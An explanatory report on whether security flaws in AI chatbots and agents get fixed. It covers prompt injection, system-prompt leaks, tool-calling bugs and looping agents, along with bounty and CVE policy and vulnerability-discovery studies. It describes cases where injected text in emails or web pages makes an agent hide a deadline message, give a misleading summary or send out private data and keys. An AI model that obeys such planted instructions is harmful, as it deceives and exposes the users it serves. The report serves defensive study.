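# Do security flaws in AI tools get fixed over time?

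## AI tools, agents and the four kinds of flaw

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Since 2022 companies have connected chatbots to web browsers, mailboxes, code and other software, so they can now look things up, change files and send messages as well as answer questions. Security researchers found flaws in these connected systems almost at once, and they still report flaws of the same kinds. Many people assume that security will improve as the models grow more capable. Four kinds of flaw have a long enough record to test this assumption: leaked system prompts, injection through plugins and web browsing, flaws in tool calling, and agents that run without stopping. The record for each can show whether developers removed the flaw, made it rarer, limited the damage or only renamed it.

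### How a model comes to act

A model can only emit text, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained in announcing the first add-ons for the company's chatbot. Another process has to carry out any action the text specifies, such as sending an email. That process is ordinary software. A developer writes a program around the model, describes to the model which tools exist and how to request them, and has the program check the output for a request in the agreed form, known as a tool call. When one appears, the program runs the tool, for example to search the web or read a file, adds the result to the end of the text the model has already had, and runs the model again on the longer text.

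An agent is a model that works through many rounds of this. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt, the whole text the model reads. The prompt contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's input), definitions of the available tools, some facts about the user's computer and the user's request. The model then returns either a tool call or a message for the user. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If it returns a message, the loop ends and control goes back to the user. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the loop ends.

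Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. In an agent, the model's output determines the next step, which makes agents useful for jobs where the number of steps can't be predicted. Anything that influences the model's output therefore also influences what the software does.

The developer's instructions, the user's messages, the tool results and any retrieved documents all reach the model as one sequence of text. Codex attaches a role to each piece, and Bolin lists the roles in falling order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. But *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) points out that these labels are conventions. The model has to infer which parts carry authority, and training teaches it to do this, though not reliably.

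### An inbox, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's unread mail. The assistant has three tools, which list messages, open a message and send mail. The program builds a prompt from the system prompt ("be brief, put deadlines first"), the three tool descriptions and the request. The model returns a call to list the unread messages, which are a dentist's reminder, a note from the landlord, a shop's newsletter and a draft contract from a colleague. The program adds the list to the text and runs the model again. The model then returns calls to open each message, and the program adds the contents as they arrive. A few rounds later the model writes its summary and the loop ends.

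Nothing has gone wrong here, but the program brought in outside text when it added the messages. Neither the user nor the developer wrote them, and anyone who knows the address could have supplied part of what the model read. The shop's newsletter was in the same input as the developer's instructions.

That stream of text now also contained private data from the contract and the dentist's appointment. The model could use its tools to request more at any step, including emails it had not yet opened, which might go back ten years.

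A tool call acts outside the system when it changes something or sends information elsewhere. Sending mail is the obvious example. An assistant with only the first two tools could still write a misleading summary, but it could not send the contract to a stranger. Other actions look more harmless, but marking a message as read can make the user miss a deadline, and even fetching a web page reveals some information to the site's owner.

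### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside had posted examples. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) explained that applications built on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, joined the developer's instruction to whatever the user typed, so a user could type an instruction that contradicted the developer's. The name comes from SQL injection, a much older flaw in which a website joins a visitor's input to a database command and the database runs part of the input as a command. The standard fix for SQL injection is to pass the command and the data separately, but language models do not yet have an equivalent.

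The injected task need not be harmful. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues give the example of a model whose system prompt tells it to summarise a book. If a user gets it to write a cheesecake recipe instead, the injection has worked.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction to the model. They may want to read the system prompt, get output that the developer has forbidden, or misuse the tools. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instruction in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a tool result, and needs no access to the application. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) described indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most people assumed that only the user could prompt the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its classification of attacks on AI systems that a third party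 mounts the indirect attack and that the user is often the person harmed.

An attack is direct if it arrives in the user's own message, even if the request is elaborately disguised. In the inbox example, a direct attack would be the user trying to trick the assistant, which is mostly a problem for the developer. An indirect attack would arrive in the newsletter.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a very similar test scenario for *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. A user asks for urgent emails, and one of the messages is a fake marketing email that contains instructions for the agent. When the attack succeeds, the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out, and gives the user an ordinary-looking summary of the rest. Most agents log their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because the logs are too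 long and complex for people to inspect in practice.

### How access widened, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, attackers could reach little through AI tools. Developers were building small applications on GPT-3, such as translators. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it could draw only on its training data and the user's messages. An attacker could usually do no more than make such a system produce something foolish or disclose its instructions.

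Web access came within months. Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which combined a model with web search, in February 2023, and on 23 March OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which are add-ons that connect the chatbot to outside services. Users chose which plugins to switch on, and ChatGPT's software put a description of each one in the prompt so that the model could call it. Expedia, Slack, Shopify and Zapier were among the companies that made the first plugins. OpenAI supplied two of its own, a web browser that could fetch pages but not submit forms, and a tool that ran code in a closed environment without internet access. On the day of the launch, OpenAI also disclosed that its testers had found ways for plugins, if released without safeguards, to carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent email.

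Each new data source still needed its own custom connection. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered a common standard, usually called MCP, to replace these connections. A program called an MCP server sits in front of a service or data store and offers a list of tools. The AI application, called the client, connects to the server and passes the list to the model. Anthropic published ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems the same day. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025 and Google announced in April that it would too, according to the TechCrunch reports cited in Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*. The fifth version of the specification came out in July 2026. By then, developers were downloading the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year, according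 to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which also counts over 950 servers in the directory that Claude's users can choose from.

Coding agents spread over the same period. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI both appeared in the first half of 2025. In *Designing agentic loops*, Willison (2025) distinguishes them from earlier coding assistants by their ability to run the code they are writing and correct the errors, which requires permission to execute commands on a programmer's machine.

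Browser agents let models operate a computer with mouse clicks and keystrokes, working from screenshots. Anthropic released an early version of this ability in October 2024. OpenAI followed with an agent called Operator in January 2025 and a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. These products can fill in forms and press buttons, abilities that OpenAI had deliberately left out of its browsing tool in 2023.

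Personal agents came last. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps, became popular early in 2026. Such an agent may have access to the user's mail, calendar, files and browser at the same time. A single program can then read outside text, see private data and take actions, and the user may not be watching while it works.

### The four kinds of flaw

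A system prompt leaks when a model reveals all or part of the developer's instructions to someone who should not see them. The leak usually harms the developer. NIST observes that companies may regard a well-made prompt as a commercial secret. The damage is worse if the prompt contains a password or database key, because the leak then gives access to the system behind it and exposes the customers whose data that system holds.

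Injection through plugins and web browsing is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the attack arrives in content that a connected chatbot fetches. The user asks for something harmless, the model reads a page or message that an attacker has prepared, and its next tool call does what the attacker wants. Typically, the user's private data is stolen (data exfiltration) or an action is taken in the user's name. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Recorded incidents are still fairly few, so the ranking reflects expert judgement more than a count of victims.

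Flaws in tool calling are in the software that carries out the model's requests. For example, a tool meant to read files in one folder may not check the location it is given, and so return files from anywhere on the machine. Programmers made this mistake long before language models existed, and an attacker can often exploit it without involving a model. The person or company running the tool is harmed first. Because these are ordinary software bugs, many of them have a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched that catalogue and confirmed 24 entries about MCP, disclosed up to February 2026.

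The two kinds of problem can also combine when an injected instruction leads the model to send a faulty tool the input that breaks it. An agent's own protections don't always extend to tools that other people supply. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts what commands can touch, covers only Codex's own tool for running commands. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

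The fourth flaw needs no attacker. An agent loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, which may never happen. Anthropic's guide mentions a maximum number of rounds as a common safeguard, and warns that autonomy brings higher costs and compounding errors. Errors compound because a mistake in the third step becomes part of what the model reads in the fourth. The flaw first harms whoever pays for the computing, and then the owner of any system the agent keeps acting on.

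The bill can grow faster than the number of steps, because in a loop like Codex's the program resends the whole text at each step. If every step adds one page, ten steps send 55 pages in total and a hundred steps send 5,050. Bolin explains that reusing stored results from earlier rounds can reduce the computation to roughly one page's worth per step, but only while the earlier text stays exactly the same. An attacker can also cause the problem on purpose. NIST notes that researchers have shown that a short injected instruction can make a model loop.

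## What counts as fixing a flaw, and who decides

A company that announces a fix may have removed the cause of a flaw, made attacks fail more often, limited the damage, or changed only its description of the behaviour. Users who hear "fixed" will probably assume the flaw can't come back, which is true only if the cause is gone.

| Outcome | What the company has done | In the inbox example |
|---|---|---|
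| Elimination | Removed the cause, so that no input can bring the flaw back | Nothing written in the newsletter can make the assistant obey it |
| Mitigation | Left the cause, but made the flaw harder or rarer to exploit | The assistant obeys one malicious newsletter in fifty, where it used to obey one in five |
| Containment | Limited what an attack can do once it has worked | The assistant obeys the newsletter but has no tool for sending mail |
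| Relabelling | Changed a name, a scope or a stated expectation, and left the flaw as reachable and as harmful as before | A help page now warns that messages may influence summaries |

Mitigation can look exactly like elimination in a test. If a hundred malicious newsletters all fail, the cause may be gone or the next one may still succeed, so someone has to examine how the repair works. Containment is easier to recognise because the attack still succeeds. For example, an assistant that can't send mail can still give the user a false summary. A warning on a help page counts as relabelling only when nothing else changed, since it may accompany a real limit. A new name can also be just bookkeeping, as when OWASP renames a category in its ranking.

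Whether a flaw has been eliminated or only contained also depends on the rule in question. Removing the assistant's sending tool eliminates theft by email from that assistant, but it only contains prompt injection, because the newsletter can still steer the model. Anyone who claims that a flaw is fixed should therefore state which rule now holds.

### SQL injection as the standard of elimination

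Many programs use a language called SQL to send commands to their databases. SQL injection, the flaw that prompt injection is named after, is possible when a program puts a visitor's input into its own SQL command.

A parameterised query keeps the command separate from the user's input. On a website that looks up customers by surname, for example, the program first sends the database the command with a placeholder for the surname. The database uses this to work out the structure of the command, such as which table to search and which column to compare. It inserts the surname only after that, as a value to compare with other values. If a visitor types SQL, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname and finds nobody. The developer doesn't have to predict attacks or keep a list of forbidden words.

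The history is less tidy than the remedy. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, according to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It took a decade of break-ins and data leaks to bring better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. (David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete remedy.)

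The flaw still appears because a parameterised query protects only the places where a developer uses one. Databases still accept commands that a program has pasted together. Placeholders also stand only for values, so a developer who wants to let visitors choose a table or sort order may go back to pasting text.

Language models have added another route of attack. If a model writes the whole query, the program has no trusted command to send ahead of the data. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in open-source AI software and identifies 41 that an attacker could exploit only through a language model. In seven of these, the software ran a database query that the model had generated.

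### The reported trigger and the rule behind it

A security report usually describes the trigger, which is one input or path that led to the flaw. The invariant is the security rule that should hold for every input and path. Suppose a researcher reports that a tool meant for one folder returned a file from outside it. A developer who blocks the file name in the report blocks only the trigger. To restore the invariant, the developer has to make the tool check the real location of every file just before opening it.

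Ma and colleagues showed how often a repair addresses only the trigger. They had AI coding agents try to repair the 41 vulnerabilities, along with 75 ordinary ones from the same kind of software. To succeed, a patch had to block several variants of the original attack and keep the software's normal functions working. On average, the agents repaired about a quarter of the 41. Depending on the agent, between 27% and 44% of the failures were patches that kept the software working but let at least one attack through. The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5.2-Codex, so current models may well do better.

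Two of the failures show the difference. In LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, a model-written query could make the database create files. The agent's patch blocked any query containing certain dangerous words, even if the query was harmless. The developers' patch set the database to block the dangerous action itself, however the query was worded. In the chatbot interface ChuanhuChatGPT, harmful code in a message could run in the browser of someone reading it. The agent's patch cleaned messages on one path through the program, so it missed messages in another format. The developers' patch cleaned everything at the last step before display.

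The comparison favors the developers because Ma and colleagues kept only the attack variants that the developers' own patch had blocked. If a developer's patch missed some paths, that would not have counted as a failure.

Incomplete fixes also make it hard to count flaws using the CVE catalogue. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), any insecurity that remains after an incomplete fix may get a new entry or stay under the old one. Three entries might therefore represent three separate flaws or one flaw that a developer patched three times.

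### Four hard cases

Sometimes the vendor withdraws the feature. This removes that instance of the flaw if the feature ran only on the vendor's servers, because nobody can reach it any more. If customers installed it themselves, old copies may run for years, which is why the CVE Program still recommends entries for flaws in products that no longer receive fixes. A replacement that feeds the same outside text to a model with the same tools probably has the same flaw.

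A vendor may instead document the behaviour as intended, which can be reasonable. OpenAI, in an earlier version of its bounty rules, refused reports about running code inside ChatGPT's sandbox because this was "an intended product feature". Running code there is a security flaw only if the code can get out of the sandbox, and OpenAI told researchers how to check for that. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files without asking. Other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic's documentation holds the user who switched the mode on responsible, but this doesn't stop the files from being run. The documentation would reduce harm only if users read it and left the mode off, and it is not known how many do.

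Documentation can affect whether a flaw officially counts as a vulnerability. Under the CVE rules, a default setting with surprising or poorly documented security effects should count, but one that is consistently well documented and widely known need not. A vendor could therefore get a setting out of the catalogue by describing it better, while leaving every user as exposed as before.

A common repair for agents is a confirmation box, which asks the user before the program runs a command or sends a message. An attack then requires the user's approval as well as manipulating the model. Microsoft's severity ratings reflect this by rating a prompt injection that steals another user's data as Critical if it needs no click and Important if it needs one or more. The box is a mitigation as long as every route to the action passes through it and users sometimes refuse. Anthropic warns in its Claude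 Code documentation that an approved command can still write anywhere the user's account can, and offers a sandbox for those who want the operating system to enforce a limit. If people nearly always approve a harmful request that appears among fifty harmless ones, the box mostly shifts blame from the vendor to the user, so judging it requires knowing how often they do.

Finally, suppose the attack success rate falls from 20% to 1%. This is mitigation, because the cause is still there, and its value depends on what the 1% means. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, an attacker who can keep trying still gets through. Ten attempts at 20% give an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and at 1% the same chance takes about 222 attempts. The extra attempts are a real obstacle only if someone notices the failures. But the 1% might also mean that one attack text in a hundred works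 every time. An attacker who finds that text then has a success rate of 100%, so the average is a poor measure of the danger. Judging the mitigation therefore requires knowing how the successes are distributed and whether the testers adjusted their attacks to the new defence.

### How bug bounty rules draw the line

The vendor is usually the first to decide whether a report describes a flaw. Many vendors run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reports, and the programme rules set out what the vendor will treat as a security problem.

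AI companies now generally accept reports of indirect prompt injection if the attack harms someone other than the person typing. Google's AI bounty of October 2025 covers an injected instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. SecurityWeek reported basic rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in Google's main products. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* normally pays nothing for injections that affect only the attacker.

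OpenAI (2026) opened a separate safety bounty in March for problems that don't meet its definition of a security vulnerability. It accepts reports of attacks in which text from a third party hijacks a user's agent, provided that the attack works at least 50% of the time. The attack in the last hard case would have fallen below that threshold both before the improvement, when it worked 20% of the time, and after it, when it worked 1% of the time, so the bounty would have recorded neither the problem nor the improvement.

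Microsoft does not consider extracting a system prompt to be a vulnerability, so by its definition, getting Copilot to reveal its instructions does not expose a flaw that needs fixing. Its Copilot bounty also lists attempts to leak the prompt among the reports that typically earn no award. Microsoft does, however, rate the extraction of another user's confidential input as Important.

Most of these companies also exclude jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own content rules. Their reasons partly apply to prompt injection too. OpenAI wrote in its earlier rules that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024), by two Google employees, explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, that staff struggle to tell a new one from a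 duplicate, and that the supply may be infinite. It adds that when staff can't reproduce a report, they don't know whether the report is wrong, whether they have made a mistake, or whether the behaviour happens once in a hundred tries.

Google had already drawn a similar distinction for its products in general. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* separate security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent to a feature and call for protections against large-scale misuse. This is close to the difference between eliminating a flaw and mitigating it. The distinction is fair, but it lets a vendor decide in advance which flaws it will not try to eliminate.

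### What researchers reply

Brown and Jaycox report that the researchers who wrote to Google mostly asked it to "do more", meaning it should accept reports of more kinds of flaw. Others dispute particular decisions. The engineer John Russell published four issues in Microsoft Copilot, including direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed the system prompt. According to the security company TecnetOne, Microsoft replied that the issues did not meet its criteria for vulnerabilities. Both sides could be right about the facts, since they disagreed about whether a known limitation of language models is also a flaw in the product.

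The security company Tenable got a similar answer when it reported an injection through file names in GitHub's coding assistant. The vendor said this was not a security issue because an existing setting, in which users mark a project folder as trusted, should mitigate it. Tenable published *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* anyway. According to its timeline, it had needed four weeks to find a channel for submitting the report. Since August 2026, the CVE rules have required vendors that assign CVE numbers to their own flaws to offer a way to request an entry without restrictive terms, or lose their right to decide first.

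Vendors sometimes widen the scope of flaws they accept. Anthropic excludes issues with model content and responses from its main bounty, but after the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that injected text could make Claude send out a user's private data, the company began to treat such flaws as reportable, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*.

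Even a generous bounty programme is a poor guide to how many flaws remain. Google (2023) excluded issues it already knew about from its first AI bounty rules. Microsoft may decline reports that fit a pattern for which it is investigating "broad mitigations". Anthropic is working on a more general fix for ways to bypass Claude Code's permission box, and will probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix will cover them. These policies are sensible uses of a budget, but they mean that paid reports can stop while the flaw is still open.

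### When a hosted service gets a CVE

A CVE entry puts a flaw on the public record whether or not the vendor pays for the report. Older CVE rules excluded flaws in cloud services that customers did not control, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, worked with the CVE board on possible changes. Under the current rules, the organisations that assign entries may not decide whether to assign one solely on the type of technology, with cloud services and artificial intelligence given as examples. Entries for products that exist only on a vendor's servers carry a special tag.

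An organisation that assigns CVE entries should create one if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is or will soon be public, and the product falls within its remit. The vendor often decides first. If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to create an entry or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the CVE Program must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, that body must have another organisation assign the entry within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

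The vendor has more say over flaws that are still private. The rules recommend disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm or when other people need to act. When a vendor repairs a flaw on its own servers, customers usually have nothing to install, so the potential for harm is often the only reason left to disclose it. If the vendor never discloses the flaw, the rules forbid an entry for it unless someone else discloses it or is expected to.

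Two more provisions matter for AI tools. Under the first, bypassing a detection method that is widely known to be imperfect should not normally count as a new vulnerability, so a prompt injection filter can fail repeatedly without a new entry each time. Under the second, simply flooding a service until it runs out of resources should not count either, but a product's lack of common defences against flooding may count. That could cover an agent loop with no limit on its rounds.

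Companies can also leave a flaw out of the catalogue when users do need to act. Aonan Guan and a team from Johns Hopkins University used prompt injection to steal access keys through agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub that run automated jobs on code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, all three companies paid for the reports, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE. Guan told The Register that some users had set their systems to stay on a vulnerable version, and without an advisory "may never know they are vulnerable".

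### What a silent repair leaves behind

When a vendor repairs a hosted service, the old version disappears, so outsiders can't compare it with the new one the way Ma and colleagues could with open-source code. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) reports that researchers, including Rehberger, found a way to steal data through Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, and that Microsoft fixed the flaw without disclosing how. The public knows that the reported attack stopped working, but not whether Copilot now keeps private data private or Microsoft only blocked one way of stealing it.

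Writing about attempts to plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory, Microsoft has also said that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours from earlier reports. This is weak evidence of a fix. Brown and Jaycox warn that a problem with a model can disappear and come back as its training changes, so a failed attempt to reproduce it may show only that the model has changed since the report.

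### Questions to ask of a repair

The best evidence that a flaw's cause is gone is a design or a piece of code that makes the attack impossible, as a parameterised query does for SQL injection. A long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence, and a vendor's statement that it has addressed the issue is weaker still.

Tests with varied attacks can help show whether the rule holds on other paths, and so can later reports. If researchers break the same rule through a different tool or file format a few months later, the first repair probably blocked only the original trigger.

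A lower attack success rate is not enough to show that harm has fallen, because people may be using the product more or giving it access to more data. If the rate falls to a twentieth of what it was while attackers make thirty times as many attempts, more attacks will succeed than before.

To find out whether anything besides the name changed, one can compare what an attacker could reach before and after. If the same text still reaches the same model, with the same data and tools, the flaw is still there.

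## The argument that security catches up with capability

SQL injection was once common and is now rare in websites, so a dangerous flaw can fade once developers have a good remedy. Many people expect AI tools to follow the same course, perhaps faster, because AI can help with the repairs. Their argument needs five premises:

1. Use exposes flaws. The more people use a product, the sooner someone runs into its faults and reports them.
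2. Developers repair the flaws that come to light.
3. The repairs hold.
4. New features do not add flaws faster than developers close old ones.
5. More capable models are harder to fool.

If all five are true, a product has fewer flaws each year and the remaining ones become harder to exploit. Recent progress has made this more plausible. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and software vulnerabilities up to early November, found that by October 2025 AI agents could discover, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, goes further in an article by the security company ReversingLabs, arguing that an AI system needs enough freedom to find and close its own security gaps, so restricting it for safety leaves it less secure.

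An invented example shows how the premises depend on each other. Suppose a product has 100 flaws. Each year people discover 40% of the flaws present, developers repair 90% of those, and 93% of the repairs hold. This removes about a third of the flaws each year (0.40 × 0.90 × 0.93 ≈ 0.33). If new features add 20 flaws a year, the total falls towards 60, where lasting repairs equal new flaws. If they add 40, the total rises towards 120, even though the discovery and repair rates are the same.

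This argument assumes that flaws are separate and that developers can fix them one by one. That is true of a missing folder check in a file-reading tool. But prompt injection has one underlying cause, which attackers can exploit with any number of different texts, so blocking a thousand of them might leave just as many that work.

### Whether flaws run out

Normal use exposes some faults more readily than others. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a study presented in 2004, points out that ordinary bugs often cause obvious failures in normal operation, whereas someone usually has to look for a security flaw to find it. Indirect prompt injection can also occur without an obvious failure. The user in Dziemian and colleagues' test got an ordinary-looking summary with one message missing, and had no reason to report anything.

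Even wide use does not guarantee that anyone looks for flaws. OpenSSL encrypts much of the web's traffic, but its developers had recorded few vulnerabilities before the Heartbleed flaw caused a crisis in 2014. By the end of 2016, they had tripled their monthly code changes and found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). The paper concludes that a project may have few known flaws only because it puts little effort into finding them. Better evidence for the premise would be a record of how long flaws stay hidden and how often researchers find them before attackers do.

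Rescorla tested whether this searching depletes the supply of flaws. If a release has a fixed number of flaws and each is equally likely to be the next one found, every repair leaves fewer to find, and the rate of discovery should fall exponentially. He looked for that decline in ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, as it stood in May 2003. He kept only programs with at least 20 entries and known release dates, which left 1,678 vulnerabilities.

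Rescorla first followed Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws each. Neither a straight line nor an exponential curve showed a significant fall in the rate of discovery for any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year in which they had entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The samples were small and irregular, and Rescorla concluded only that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, even though he had mostly chosen simplifications that favoured a decline.

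The result matters because publishing a flaw also reveals it to attackers, who can use it against anyone who has not yet installed the fix. Rescorla reasoned that publication reduces break-ins only if attackers would probably have found the flaw themselves. If secret attacks before publication did as much damage as open attacks afterwards, the chance of attackers finding it would have to be above one half. In software with a practically endless supply of flaws, the chance that someone finds the same flaw again is small.

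Two years later, Ozment and Schechter did find a decline, in *Milk or Wine*. They studied the operating system OpenBSD because its developers had long prioritized security and kept a public archive of every change. Rescorla had relied on the version numbers in a database, but Ozment and Schechter went through old source code by hand to find the release in which each flaw first appeared. They covered fifteen versions and 140 vulnerabilities reported from May 1998 to November 2005.

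Of these, 87 were already present in the first version they studied. Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and the one that fitted the data put the rate at about one report every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. Under that model, an estimated 68% of the original flaws had been found. But finding half of the original flaws in the sample took more than two and a half years. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005), an earlier analysis, had predicted that the decline would begin sooner and be faster.

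Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how many people were searching for flaws, so part of the fall could reflect fading interest. They also counted a flaw as fixed from the first attempted repair, even if that repair was faulty. Their study therefore supports the idea that flaws can run out, but it can't show that repairs work.

Later work supports this for some projects. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with time. But *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution*, published in XRDS, a magazine for computing students, reports no significant trend across a larger set of projects, although security bugs rose or fell strongly in individual ones. Age alone does not seem to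 be enough to improve security. OpenBSD's developers had carried out an extensive audit before the study began.

The OpenBSD result may not carry over to chatbots. At least 61% of the lines in the last version that Ozment and Schechter examined had not changed since the first, so the same code was open to inspection for years. AI companies replace their models far more often, and retraining can bring back an old problem, as Brown and Jaycox warned.

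A falling rate of reports does not always mean that few flaws are left. In the software for which Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. Those flaws had remained in the software through a decade of use and inspection. AI tools probably helped to find them, but fewer than 3% of this year's CVE records name an AI system as the finder, so AI's share of the increase is uncertain.

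### Whether repairs keep pace, and hold

Lbath and colleagues collected the data needed to test whether developers fix the flaws they know about: the share of valid reports that lead to a fix and the time each fix takes. For the timing, they used 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to vendors and gives them 120 days to respond. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

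AI has therefore not noticeably shortened the wait. However, the figures are just under the deadline, so they may reflect how vendors schedule their work more than how fast they could do it. They also include only flaws that the vendor eventually fixed. According to Chrome's public bug tracker, the browser's developers took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders between 2020 and 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report credited an AI system, they took 16 to 26 days.

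In the same period, the number of new CVE records more than doubled, from 39,638 in January to October 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Keeping the delay constant under that workload is an achievement if vendors are really fixing the additional flaws. Lbath and colleagues note that three vendors did ship many times more fixes for their own code after scanning it.

People who maintain other software have struggled more, as the share of reports that led to a fix shows:

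| Source of the reports | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent (curated reports) | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly to maintainers | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| syzbot, an automated tool older than AI agents (within 90 days) | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |

The reports differ in severity, validity and age, so how they arrived may not explain the whole gap. The syzbot figure shows that maintainers were already leaving most bulk reports unfixed before AI agents began sending them. AI has made reports much easier to produce, but someone who understands the program still has to decide which ones are real and accept a fix.

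A released fix protects only those who install it. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Hosted AI services have an advantage here because the vendor can update the product for every customer at once.

Lbath and colleagues also cite a study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which failed to remove the flaw completely. (The 93% in the invented example comes from this study.) That is a good record, but the study covers ordinary software, where a correct fix usually exists and a programmer can check it. Some patches for AI tools have closed the reported route and left a second one open, so the way to tell whether a fix held is to look for later breaks of the same rule by another route.

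### What new features add

Versions of OpenBSD released after the study's starting point introduced 53 of the 140 flaws that Ozment and Schechter examined. Version 2.4, the first of these, had the highest rate, with 33 reported flaws per million new or altered lines, compared with 8.6 for the original code. It added OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, both security features. People may have searched that code harder because it mattered more. Ozment and Schechter found no significant link between the amount of code a version added and the number of flaws it introduced, but they had only eight versions to compare.

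Shi and colleagues similarly concluded from the longer record that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. OpenBSD and Firefox could still become safer overall because flaws were being removed from their old code. A product that consists mostly of new features benefits less from this because it has less old code.

Google's Android shows that a company can also change which flaws new code introduces. For decades the most common serious flaws in such systems were memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Languages such as C allow these flaws, while memory-safe languages such as Rust are designed to prevent them. As developers adopted memory-safe languages for new code, the share of memory-safety flaws among Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, according to Google figures reported by Lbath and colleagues.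 They rate the evidence as strong because it comes from a widely used product and covers several years, although Google did the counting itself.

The new languages probably reduced memory-safety flaws, since an increase in other flaws is unlikely to explain such a large drop in the memory-safety share. Suppose Android had 100 vulnerabilities in 2019, 76 of them memory-safety flaws. If 76 such flaws were still turning up in 2025, the other kinds would have had to grow from 24 to more than 304 to bring the share below 20%.

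This is the best evidence from older software for the optimistic argument. But the improvement came from a method that rules out the mistake in most new code, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection. It would be a good precedent for AI tools if developers had a comparable way to stop a model from following instructions in a web page.

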